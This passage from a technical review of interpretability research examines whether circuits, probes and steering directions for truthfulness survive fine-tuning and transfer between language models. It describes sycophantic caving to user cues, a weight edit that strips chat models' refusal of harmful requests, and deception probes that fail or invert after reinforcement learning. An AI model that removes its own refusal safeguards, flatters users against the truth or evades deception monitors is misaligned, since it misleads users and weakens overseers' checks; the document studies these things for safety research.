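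To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced each head's output at the last token, one head at a time, with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many answers became correct again. Patching the eight best heads together on other questions corrected 92% of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while patching random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%. In Llama and Gemma, they also chose the heads using only three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. Patching those heads still corrected 60% to 98% of the errors. Biases that researchers usually study separately therefore seem to share most of their mechanism.

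Gupta and colleagues found that alignment training doesn't create this mechanism, even though people who rate answers often prefer to be agreed with. When they gave base models (models with no post-training) the questions as plain text, the models caved on 25% to 75% of the questions they could otherwise answer. In four of the six models, the post-trained version caved significantly less than the base model on the same plain text. In OLMo-2, the post-trained version caved more than the base model (43% against 33%), but the difference wasn't significant when they scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

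They also copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu-3-8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama-3.1-8B. If alignment training had written cue-following into those weights, the copy should have removed it, but the caving rate was 81% to 82% afterwards, compared with 80% before. To check that copying weights could change this behaviour at all, they copied the first twelve layers of the post-trained model into the base model, and caving in chat format rose from 21% to 90%.

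The copied heads still received their inputs from the post-trained model's other layers, so the test shows only that the difference between the models isn't in those weights. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) describes a similar dependence in the later layers of fine-tuned models. What those layers learned works better after the fine-tuned model's own early layers than after the base model's. The paper therefore recommends testing a transplanted late layer with both sets of early layers.

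Post-trained models often seem more sycophantic than base models, even if the heads were there from the start, partly because of the format of the test. Four of the six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly when the prompt was laid out as a chat, so they had few correct answers to abandon. A small amount of training was enough to change this. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On questions where Meta's chat version had given in to the cue, the new model followed it 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% after the full Tulu-3 fine-tuning on 939,000 examples.

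Patching the eight heads found in Meta's version undid 54% to 73% of the new model's errors, so the short training had activated much the same circuit. Training on just 200 examples of computer code had a similar effect on caving. Without any training, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised caving from 22% to 69%. In a separate test, the same dialogue text with the user and assistant labels removed didn't make the cue any more effective.

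A researcher who tested the base model only in chat format would have concluded that it had no cue-following circuit. So when a target has to survive post-training, the formats researchers test beforehand matter as much as the components.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 published versions of their models from each stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, then *direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option before and after reinforcement learning. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, but reinforcement learning had changed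 its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

To find out where the increase came from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two stages. They ran both versions of a model on the same prompt and recorded how much each token attended to every other. They then ran one version again with the other's patterns in six middle layers, leaving everything else unchanged. These layers lie just below the heads that attend to the letter of the suggested option. If $s$ is the cue's effect in a given version, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

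$$M=\frac{s_{\text{swapped}}-s_{\text{own}}}{s_{\text{other}}-s_{\text{own}}}.$$

Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 20 points before reinforcement learning and by 26 points after it. If the swap increases the cue's effect in the earlier version to 24.2 points, $M$ is 0.7.

The swap moved 61% to 73% of the difference for suggested answers in both 7-to-8-billion-parameter models and in both directions. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct. Swapping random sets of six layers from elsewhere in the network always moved less than 30%. In OLMo, more than half of the difference came from the queries alone, which help determine which tokens each head attends to.

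Reinforcement learning thus made an existing circuit more influential. A target based only on whether the cue-following heads were present would give the same result for both versions, although one was easier to mislead. Forbidding the circuit altogether would also remove the help these heads give when the user is right. In Gemma-2-2B, cutting attention to the cue by 90% removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added.

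### Limits of the cue-following result

The circuit is less compact in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the eight best heads undid only 44% of the errors and the sixteen best undid 58%. It also explains little of the sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions. When models answered in their own words, patching the circuit undid 15.6% of the errors in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.4% for the best random set in Llama. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some of these heads may simply select answer letters.

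The attention swap covers only one pair of Tulu-3 models and one pair of OLMo-2 models, with fewer than 60 questions per pair. The researchers also report that the results missed thirteen of the criteria they had set for success. The most important miss is that in Tulu, some of the random layer sets in the first round of controls moved as much of the difference as the middle layers did. These sets included layer 17, which contains the head with the strongest influence on the answer, and swapping that layer alone moved 64% to 68% of the difference. The second round of controls excluded layer 17. The change is therefore concentrated in a region of the Tulu model, but it isn't confined to the six layers the researchers had picked.

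These limits cast more doubt on how far the result generalises than on the finding that the heads existed before alignment training, which is well supported in the models tested. Post-training may still have changed the heads, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning may disturb circuits less than supervised fine-tuning does. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and compared its attention heads before and after. They found each circuit by learning which heads they had to patch to change the answer. At the models' best performance on the new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning.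 It also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its outputs moved further from the original model's.

The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, so some overlap is expected by chance. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads. A random set of that size would include 46% of the original circuit, and this one included 52%. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 heads and included 68% of the original, compared with 51% expected by chance. Allowing for chance reduces the gap between the two methods from 16 percentage points to about 11.

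The supervised model's overlap is so close to chance that either fine-tuning replaced nearly the whole circuit or the search doesn't reliably find the same heads twice. Searching the unchanged model several times would help show which. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so the comparison concerns using it after supervised fine-tuning, not instead of it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning restored heads that supervised fine-tuning had displaced, which would be surprising if true, but they tested only one model.

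Further training can change a model's behaviour even when it keeps a circuit's heads. In Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, reinforcement learning worked through existing attention heads but still made the models more responsive to misleading cues.

### An edit that survives without its effect

A mechanism can also remain in the weights and stop controlling the behaviour it was meant to control. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. They first found a direction $d$ that separates the hidden states of requests a model refuses from those of requests it answers. They then changed each matrix $W$ that writes to the hidden states:

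$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W.$$

After this edit, the matrix can't write anything along $d$. In two of the models, only part of the signal was removed, and the amount varied between layers.

Next, they trained the edited models on ordinary data. For supervised fine-tuning, they used general instructions and answers, in which roughly one answer in a thousand was a refusal. In separate runs, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

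| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour. The obvious explanation is that training had put the deleted weights back. To test this, Glass and colleagues compared the edit $E$ with the later change in the weights $U$:

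$$\text{reversal}=-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\|E\|^2}.$$

The reversal is 100% if training exactly undoes the edit and 0% if it changes the weights in an unrelated direction. It never exceeded 0.79% in any of the 20 runs. The models had started refusing again even though the edit was almost entirely intact.

How they did it is unknown. Another direction may now carry the signal to refuse, perhaps through components that already existed. The researchers didn't trace the new route or remove the original direction again to see whether refusal still depended on it.

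Their second edit shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. The fine-tuning data contained little that rewarded long answers, and the average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning. Three models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B lost most of it, and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. The researchers conclude that an edit's effect fades to the extent that training pushes against it. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by varying the number of refusals in the data. They also caution against using the table to compare training methods, because the two methods used different data and settings.

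The result suggests that checking a target by inspecting weights could miss the return of the behavior the target was meant to prevent. Suppose developers remove the direction that represents what a grader wants to hear, so that a model's answer about Sydney can't depend on it. During further fine-tuning, the model could learn to please graders through a different mechanism, even though the direction is still absent from its weights.

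### Why some circuits seem to move and others to stay

The two sides' results can both be true of one model because they measured different things. Extracting a new circuit after each stage shows which parts now have the largest effects, while patching a fixed set of heads tests whether those heads can still change the answer. Eight heads may still undo most errors after hundreds of weaker connections have changed rank. The reports of movement also need a baseline from an unchanged model, because repeated searches of one model can return different circuits. Some of the turnover that Mousavi and colleagues saw could therefore occur without any training.

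The size of the parts being compared explains another apparent conflict. According to *Navigating by Old Maps*, attention changes the most during fine-tuning, yet the cue-following circuit survives even though it consists of attention heads. Reinforcement learning changed that circuit largely by changing how the layers below the heads attend, while the heads kept their role. Measuring every connection would therefore show a large difference, but examining what the heads do would show the same mechanism with more influence.

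The training data differed as well. In the studies where circuits moved, the models were trained on the same task or facts whose circuit was being tracked. The 200 assistant examples that activated cue-following contained no cues, so nothing in them rewarded a different way of handling cues. Together with the steering results, this suggests that further training is least likely to change a mechanism when it is about something else, and most likely to change it when it rewards a different response to the same inputs. None of these studies tested this by tracking one circuit under different training data.

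A mechanism for truthful answers would not usually have that protection, because much of post-training is about how models answer factual questions. Suppose that before reinforcement learning, changing a model's comparison of "Sydney" with "Canberra" reliably changes its answer. Afterwards the comparison may still affect the answer, but a user's "I think it's Sydney" may now outweigh it. To catch this, a researcher would have to measure how strongly the comparison affects the answer after each round of training, on prompts with and without a user's opinion, and also check whether the answers are correct.

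## Carrying a probe or a steering direction into another model

A probe trained on a model usually works without changes after light fine-tuning, because the hidden states keep much the same coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes also carry over from base models to distilled ones, which learn from another model's outputs, even though the representations rotate. Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so researchers have to translate a truth direction from one before using it in the other.

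The alternative to translation is to collect labelled statements and search the new model from scratch. Translation needs only ordinary text that both models can read, so it is attractive when labels are expensive or when people can't reliably judge what is true.

### Why probes and steering directions need different rules

To fit a map from model A to model B, the researcher runs both on the same neutral sentences and saves one hidden state per sentence from each, usually at the last token. If $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ are the two hidden states for sentence $x$, the researcher looks for the matrix $M$ and constant $b$ that minimise

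$$\sum_x\|h_B(x)-Mh_A(x)-b\|^2+\alpha\|M\|_F^2.$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting B's hidden states from A's. The second, $\alpha$ times the sum of the squared entries of $M$, reduces overfitting to the sample. This is *ridge regression*. The sentences are not labelled for truth or any other concept, so a carried direction can work only if the map happens to match A's direction for that concept to B's.

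To carry a steering direction $\delta$ from model A into model B, multiply it by $M$. This works because $\delta$ is a displacement. If A's hidden state moves from $h$ to $h+\delta$, the corresponding state in B moves by $M\delta$, and the constant $b$ cancels. Multiplying by $M$ is not generally right for a probe, even though a probe from A is a list of numbers of the same length as $\delta$.

A probe $w$ gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w^\top h$. To give the same score in B, the probe has to undo the map $M$ from A to B, so it becomes $(M^{-1})^\top w$. When the two models' hidden states differ in length, $M$ has no inverse, so the researcher fits a second map $N$ from B back to A and uses $N^\top w$. Similarly, switching from kilometres to metres turns a distance of 3 km into 3,000 m, but turns a temperature drop of 6 degrees per kilometre into 0.006 degrees per metre.

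Suppose each model has two coordinates, and B stores the first at twice A's scale and the second at the same scale. Then $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$.

| | In model A | In B, each by its own rule | In B, both multiplied by $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Change in the probe's score after steering | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In A, steering raises the probe's score by $1\times1+1\times1=2$. The correct rules preserve this, since $2\times0.5+1\times1=2$. Multiplying both vectors by $M$ gives $2\times2+1\times1=5$, because the probe's weight on the doubled coordinate is doubled instead of halved. If a map only rotates the hidden states, the two rules give the same vector. They differ to the extent that the models stretch their coordinates differently.

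### Maps within a model family

The easiest case is a pair of models from one family, with the same tokenizer and similar training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between smaller and larger models in three families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty for failing to undo each other. To check the maps, they ran the early layers of the smaller model, mapped the result, and fed it through the later layers of the larger model to get a prediction. The table shows the loss on web text, where lower is better.

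| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models. That description is fair for GPT-2, but no combination did better than the smaller model alone, and the Gemma combination did much worse. The map loses much of the information that the larger model's later layers need.

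Probes nevertheless carried over well. Across eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia-70M were on average about as accurate in Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. In a harder test, probes that used only a few features from a carried-over sparse autoencoder did poorly at recognising code and languages unless the researchers retrained them.

The goal of steering was to make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. Each language's steering direction was the average difference between hidden states on text in that language and on English text. For five of the twenty languages, the table shows the share of 163 responses that were in the intended language.

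| Language | 2B, own direction | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |

Greek is the most instructive case because both models have a direction that works, but the map doesn't take one to the other. The researchers fitted the map on web text, and steering carried over better for languages that are common there, so the fitting data probably contained too little Greek. In Italian, the 9B model's own direction hardly worked, which makes the carried one look excellent by comparison. The receiving model's own direction therefore isn't always a good baseline for judging the carried one.

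Steering directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the same models. The team suspects the cause is the tokens that mark conversation turns, which don't occur in ordinary web text. The map was fitted without them, but the steering directions came from hidden states at the end of a chat prompt. This matters for alignment targets because a deployed assistant receives nearly all its input in that format.

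A map from a smaller model also can't cover every direction in a larger one. Gemma 2 2B's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's has 3,584, so directions mapped from the 2B model to the 9B model all lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. If the larger model represents something outside that subspace, no direction mapped from the smaller model will match it.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same two sizes of Gemma and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, some about its own dispositions, such as whether it agrees that it can pursue its goals better by working in secret. They steered the model once with its own direction and once with one carried over from the 2B model, then compared how strongly it preferred one answer. The two sets of preferences correlated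 highly on most tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Both sets come from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate perfectly if neither direction had any effect. The researchers also report low average errors between the two sets, but the errors would be low whenever both directions had only small effects. Their formula also adds the constant $b$ to the carried direction, although $b$ should cancel, so part of what they added was the same for every task.

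Bello and colleagues offer a second argument, from sparse autoencoders. They used a linear map to predict the 2B model's dictionary of 16,384 feature directions from the 9B model's dictionary. The error was about 114, far lower than for random matrices. But a regression with 3,584 inputs accounts for about 22% of the variation by chance, so if every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, two unrelated dictionaries would give an error of about 113. The random matrices probably gave a larger error only because their entries were larger. A chance-level result is unsurprising, because the researchers hadn't paired up the features of the two dictionaries.

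They mention concurrent work by Narmeen Oozeer and others, who carried steering interventions between models, including some for safety. Oozeer's group relied mainly on a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones. The group also fitted the map on the data that produced the steering directions. That may be sensible for an application, but it doesn't test whether a map fitted on neutral text would have found the same correspondence.

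### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared how well probes and steering directions carry over by moving both between the same pairs of models, which none of the studies above did. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from three developers, and fitted a map for each of the six ordered pairs on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. Their two main concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews.

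They first showed that the best probe and the best steering direction differ even within one model. The usual steering direction is the *mean difference* $\Delta\mu$, the average hidden state for one class minus the average for the other. A good probe also takes into account how much the hidden states vary within each class. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions proportional to

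$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma$ describes that variation and $\lambda$ controls how much it counts. When $\lambda$ is very large, the result is the mean difference.

Suppose a concept raises two coordinates by 1 each, but the second has nine times the variance of the first for unrelated reasons. The best probe gives the second coordinate one ninth of the weight. Steering along that probe would hardly move the second coordinate, even if later layers depend on it.

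To compare directions fairly, the researchers set the strength of each so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same small amount. For truthfulness, steering along the direction that probed best shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference did. In the extreme case, Gemma, the mean difference barely separated true from false answers (it scored 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing), but steering along it still worked.

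They therefore carried over the best probe for reading and the mean difference for steering. The table shows the performance of each in the receiving model as a percentage of what that model's own direction achieved. For probes, performance is measured above chance.

| From → to | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
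| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and steering kept less in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. By those criteria, nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. They present the result as a tendency in three models.

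Some of the gap between probes and steering comes from how probes are scored. A probe with a near-perfect score can lose a third of the separation between classes and still keep about 85% of its performance above chance. On a direct measure of separation, probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in 9 of 12 cases, including all six truthfulness cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma affects eight of them.

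The maps are a bigger worry because they fit the truthfulness texts poorly. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variation in the receiving model's hidden states on neutral text, but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts. Poor maps could explain much of the loss in steering. They would hurt steering more than probing if their errors add irrelevant components to the carried direction. Those components would disturb the model's other predictions, so the researcher would have to steer more gently, while a somewhat noisy probe can still rank most true answers above false ones.

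The choice of rule had a large effect. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma using the rule for steering directions, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their performance, compared with 86% to 91% under the correct rule. When they carried Gemma's steering directions into the other two models using the rule for probes, the directions had almost no effect. Someone who used the wrong rule could easily have concluded that Gemma represents these concepts differently.

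A carried direction can also work without resembling the receiving model's own, so a low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the transfer failed. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma were roughly perpendicular to Gemma's mean difference, with cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02, but they steered about 70% as strongly as it did. Most of Gemma's mean difference apparently lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

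For both concepts, the researchers measured shifts in preference, which may be too small to change what a model says. They used a third concept, "unknown", to test whether steering made models admit ignorance more often, and based the labels on each model's record of answering factual questions correctly. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while carried steering directions produced 30% to 79% as many extra admissions on uncertain questions as the model's own direction did. This gap between probes and steering is the widest in the study. Part of it may reflect real differences between the three models, because the sets of questions they couldn't answer overlapped only moderately.

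*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a more favorable result from Agarwal, who carried steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Carried directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.14$). But the baseline was already 65.7%, so the test barely separates good directions from bad ones. The win rate also measures only whether steering had an effect at the best strength for each pair, not how large the effect was.

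### Rotations fitted on words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared models by what their hidden states *do* to the output. They used the *Jacobian lens*, which Wes Gurnee and others had introduced earlier in 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state changes when someone nudges each number at an earlier layer $\ell$. The lens averages this over many texts and positions:

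$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\right],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

The sum covers the nudged position $p$ and every later position $p'$, and $L$ is the last layer. The model uses the vector $u_t$ to compute the score of word $t$ from the final hidden state. The result $v_t$ is the direction at layer $\ell$ that raises the word's score fastest. Suppose the score of "dog" is the first number of the final hidden state, and that number rises by 3 for each unit added to the first coordinate at layer $\ell$ and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Then the vector for "dog" at layer $\ell$ is (3, 1).

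These vectors are rates of change, so they follow the rule for probes when the coordinates are rescaled. Murphy and Brostow add them to hidden states as steering directions, which follow the other rule. The two rules match between models only if the models' coordinates differ by a rotation, so the study depends on whether a rotation is enough to relate them.

The researchers prove that, within a single model, the angles between vectors in its hidden space depend on what the model computes and not on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Before each block of a language model reads a hidden state, the model rescales it to a fixed length. If someone stretched one coordinate, this rescaling would shrink different hidden states by different amounts, and no later matrix could undo that. The proof doesn't cover two separately trained models, so the researchers had to measure how well those agree.

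They computed the vectors for 1,456 words in 23 language models from five families and compared the models using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated representations. Agreement between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The vectors $u_t$ alone, without any of the layers in between, already agreed at 0.64, and models that kept their trained output vocabulary but had random weights in every layer scored 0.57. So the layers add agreement, but most of the 0.78 would remain without them.

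To test steering, the researchers fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from one model to the other. They did this for 56 ordered pairs of models. In late layers, the carried vectors raised the log-probability of the intended word by 17.6, about as much as the receiving model's own vectors did (17.3). The researchers were more interested in side effects on other words. Steering toward "river" should also raise "stream" more than "spoon", and the carried vector should affect some 2,500 other words in the same pattern as the receiving model's own vector.

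| Map | Correlation with the model's own side effects, middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation after evening out the scales within each model | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The correlation with the rotation was thus 92% of the correlation with an unrestricted linear map. This doesn't mean that steering kept 92% of its strength. The last row suggests that the remaining gap comes mostly from models stretching their coordinates differently, as in the two-coordinate example, rather than from a more complicated mismatch.

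The side effects varied more between models. Steering two models from different families, each with its own vector for the same word, produced side effects that correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. A researcher who has checked the side effects of steering in one model would have to check them again in another.

### From text to images

Murphy and Brostow also carried word vectors from language models into models that handle images. For the first two rows of the table, they subtracted the vector of the object in the original picture or prompt from the vector of a new object.

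| Receiving model | What they measured | Carried vector | Model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images | Names the new object | 87% | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object | 55% | 89% |
| Image classifiers trained without text | Rise in the target's relative score | 3.10 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from those classifiers | Rise in the target's relative score | 3.11 | 15.7 |

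The first two models learned from paired images and text, which could explain why they line up with language models. The classifiers learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Transfer worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model. This is strong evidence of some shared structure, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as large as with the receiving model's own vectors. About two thirds of the rise also went to closely related categories, so a good part of what carried over was the general kind of object.

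The appendices report further limits. Qwen3-VL named the new object in 26% to 38% of tests even when the image was unrelated, plain grey or blank, so the vector partly pushes the model towards the answer without changing how it interprets the image. On 229 more kinds of object, SDXL drew the new object in only 26% of images.

Some image models showed no sign of the shared structure. These models had been trained on unlabelled images, with a simple classifier added afterwards. Their Jacobian lens vectors agreed with those of language models less than the vectors of copies with random layers did (0.140 against 0.174 on a nearest-neighbour score), although their hidden states agreed fairly well. In models trained to match images with captions, the agreement came almost entirely from the half that processes text. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model must be trained end to end to produce words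 or categories before its vectors line up.

That limits how useful the lens is for a truth target. For the Sydney question, the lens supplies a vector for the word "No". Adding this vector makes the model more likely to say "No", whether or not the model represents the claim as false.

One experiment tested character traits, which are closer to the properties that alignment targets are about. The researchers took steering directions for seven traits from four chat models and carried them between model families with a rotation of hidden states fitted only on isolated words. The carried directions shifted every trait the researchers could test as intended, with 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction (95% interval 38% to 78%). Sadeghi and Becker found a similar result for truthfulness with different models, texts and maps. Steering directions for broad properties seem to keep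 roughly half to two thirds of their effect when carried between families.

### Checking the map before trusting it

A carried probe can indicate whether a new model represents a claim as false, and so far probes have carried over fairly reliably. Testing whether that representation drives the model's answer requires steering, but steering directions carry over less reliably, and their failures are harder to interpret. If a carried truth direction doesn't change the new model's answers, the model may not use such a direction, or the map between the models may have missed it. A researcher who had tried only the carried Greek direction would have wrongly concluded that Gemma 2 9B can't be steered into Greek.

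The map's fit on neutral text doesn't show whether the map caused the failure, since Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted the truthfulness texts much worse. A researcher should measure the fit on the kind of text the target covers, including the chat format. It also helps to carry over a second direction that works in both models and resembles the target in subject and format. If that one fails too, the map is probably at fault. Steering with random directions, and with directions computed from shuffled labels, shows how much effect any push of that size would have.

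The most direct check is to compare the carried direction with one found in the new model. That requires the new model's hidden states on labelled statements, and someone who has those could train a new probe instead. The map then saves work only on cases people can't label. A researcher could check the map on easy statements and rely on it for hard ones, but the Greek result shows that a map can work well in one region and fail in another.

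Still, there is a reason to use both a new probe and a carried one. The new probe may track something else that happens to match the labels, and the carried probe may be wrong because of errors in the map. These mistakes are largely independent, so agreement between the two probes is better evidence than either alone, provided that the original probe tracked truth.

### Honesty under pressure

That condition is the hardest to check with the concepts researchers have used so far. A positive review contains positive words, and the vector for "elephant" is defined by its effect on the word "elephant". TruthfulQA is more relevant to alignment, but nothing in Sadeghi and Becker's study pushed the models toward a false answer. An alignment target for honesty matters most when something does, such as a user insisting that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

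Probes can fail badly in such cases even without being moved to another model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that deception probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive score between 0.96 and 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. It also cites two results that are worse than guessing. After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, probes in four models averaged 0.376 outside the domain they were trained on, although the reinforcement learning had never targeted the probes. Another team reported 0.374 for models prompted to deceive.

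The paper's explanation is that the probes may never have measured truth. If a probe is trained only on conversations in which the model follows instructions to give the true answer, "true" and "the answer the prompt asks for" have the same label in every example, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The paper calls this *perfect aliasing*. When the prompts ask for the false answer, the two labels become exact opposites, and the probe's scores for them must add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.37 at detecting truth therefore scores 0.63 at detecting what the prompt asked for. As with other narrowly trained probes, the information about truth may still be in the hidden states.

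Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on what they call expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so the probes mostly ranked these statements in the wrong order.

*Rift* (2026), by contrast, reports that a linear probe for deception carries over between model families. A probe trained only on English lies also detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. Prompts that called for a lie were longer than honest ones (about 73 tokens against 43), so the probe might have been detecting length. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to match, the result across languages held, but the results across model families were mixed. The evidence that deception looks alike in different models is therefore weaker than the evidence for different languages.

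An aliased probe can still get a good transfer score. Sadeghi and Becker's measure divides the carried probe's performance by that of the receiving model's own probe. If a researcher trained both on conversations where the true answer is also the requested one, both could follow the requested answer, and the ratio would be close to 100% even though the carried probe was useless for the target. To detect this, the researcher has to test the probe in the new model on claims where the true and requested answers differ, such as the one about Sydney after the user has insisted on it.

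## Ways of stating a target so that it transfers

Suppose developers have shown that one model answers "No" when asked whether Sydney is Australia's capital because it internally compares Sydney with "Canberra", and they want to hold their next model to the same standard. The wording of the requirement determines how much the two models must have in common. The table gives five possible wordings.

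| Stated over | Requirement for the Sydney question | What the models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Named components | These six heads must carry the result of the comparison to the answer | The same components doing the same jobs |
| A direction and a map | Reversing the old model's truth direction, translated by a fitted map, must reverse the answer | A truth representation that the map can carry across |
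| A recipe with a pass mark | Changing whatever this search finds must change at least 80% of the answers | Some representation of truth that drives answers and that the search can find |
| An algorithm | The new model must reach its answer by the same steps as the old one | The steps, in any components |
| A shared concept | The model's own concept of truth must determine what it reports | The concept, in any form |

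### Named components

A requirement over named components is the simplest to check, because the researcher already knows where to intervene. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case close to the truth target. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a set with two options per question. When researchers added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

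The researchers traced the errors to features that detect harm and a single refusal feature, which together stopped the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct option. Steering against the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Guessing would produce an accuracy near 50%, so the accuracy before steering fits a model that has lost access to the correct option. It could also come from a model that reliably picks the wrong option on half of the questions.

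A target for this model could require that the refusal feature never lower attention to the correct option, so that the model either answers truthfully or openly declines. Checking this takes one intervention per prompt. Checking it on another model would take more work, because the feature belongs to a dictionary trained on this one. Anthropic also presents the finding as preliminary.

A target stated as a list of neurons doesn't need a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Using them to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Fine-tuning reuses much of what neurons already do, so such a list has a reasonable chance of still working after the same weights are updated.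 It won't carry over to a model retrained from a new seed, because the same positions will hold unrelated neurons.

A good model can fail to meet a target of this kind because it makes the same comparison in other components. A bad model can also meet the target, because its truth heads could all be present and working while something else overrides them. The cue-following heads in Tulu-3 show how such an override could arise, since a mechanism can gain influence while staying in the same components.

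### A direction and a map

A researcher can state a target as a direction that represents truth in one model's activations, then use a map between the two models' activations to find the matching direction in another model. This requires no new labels, and the models' components don't have to correspond. However, both models must represent truth, and the map must be accurate on the kind of text the target covers.

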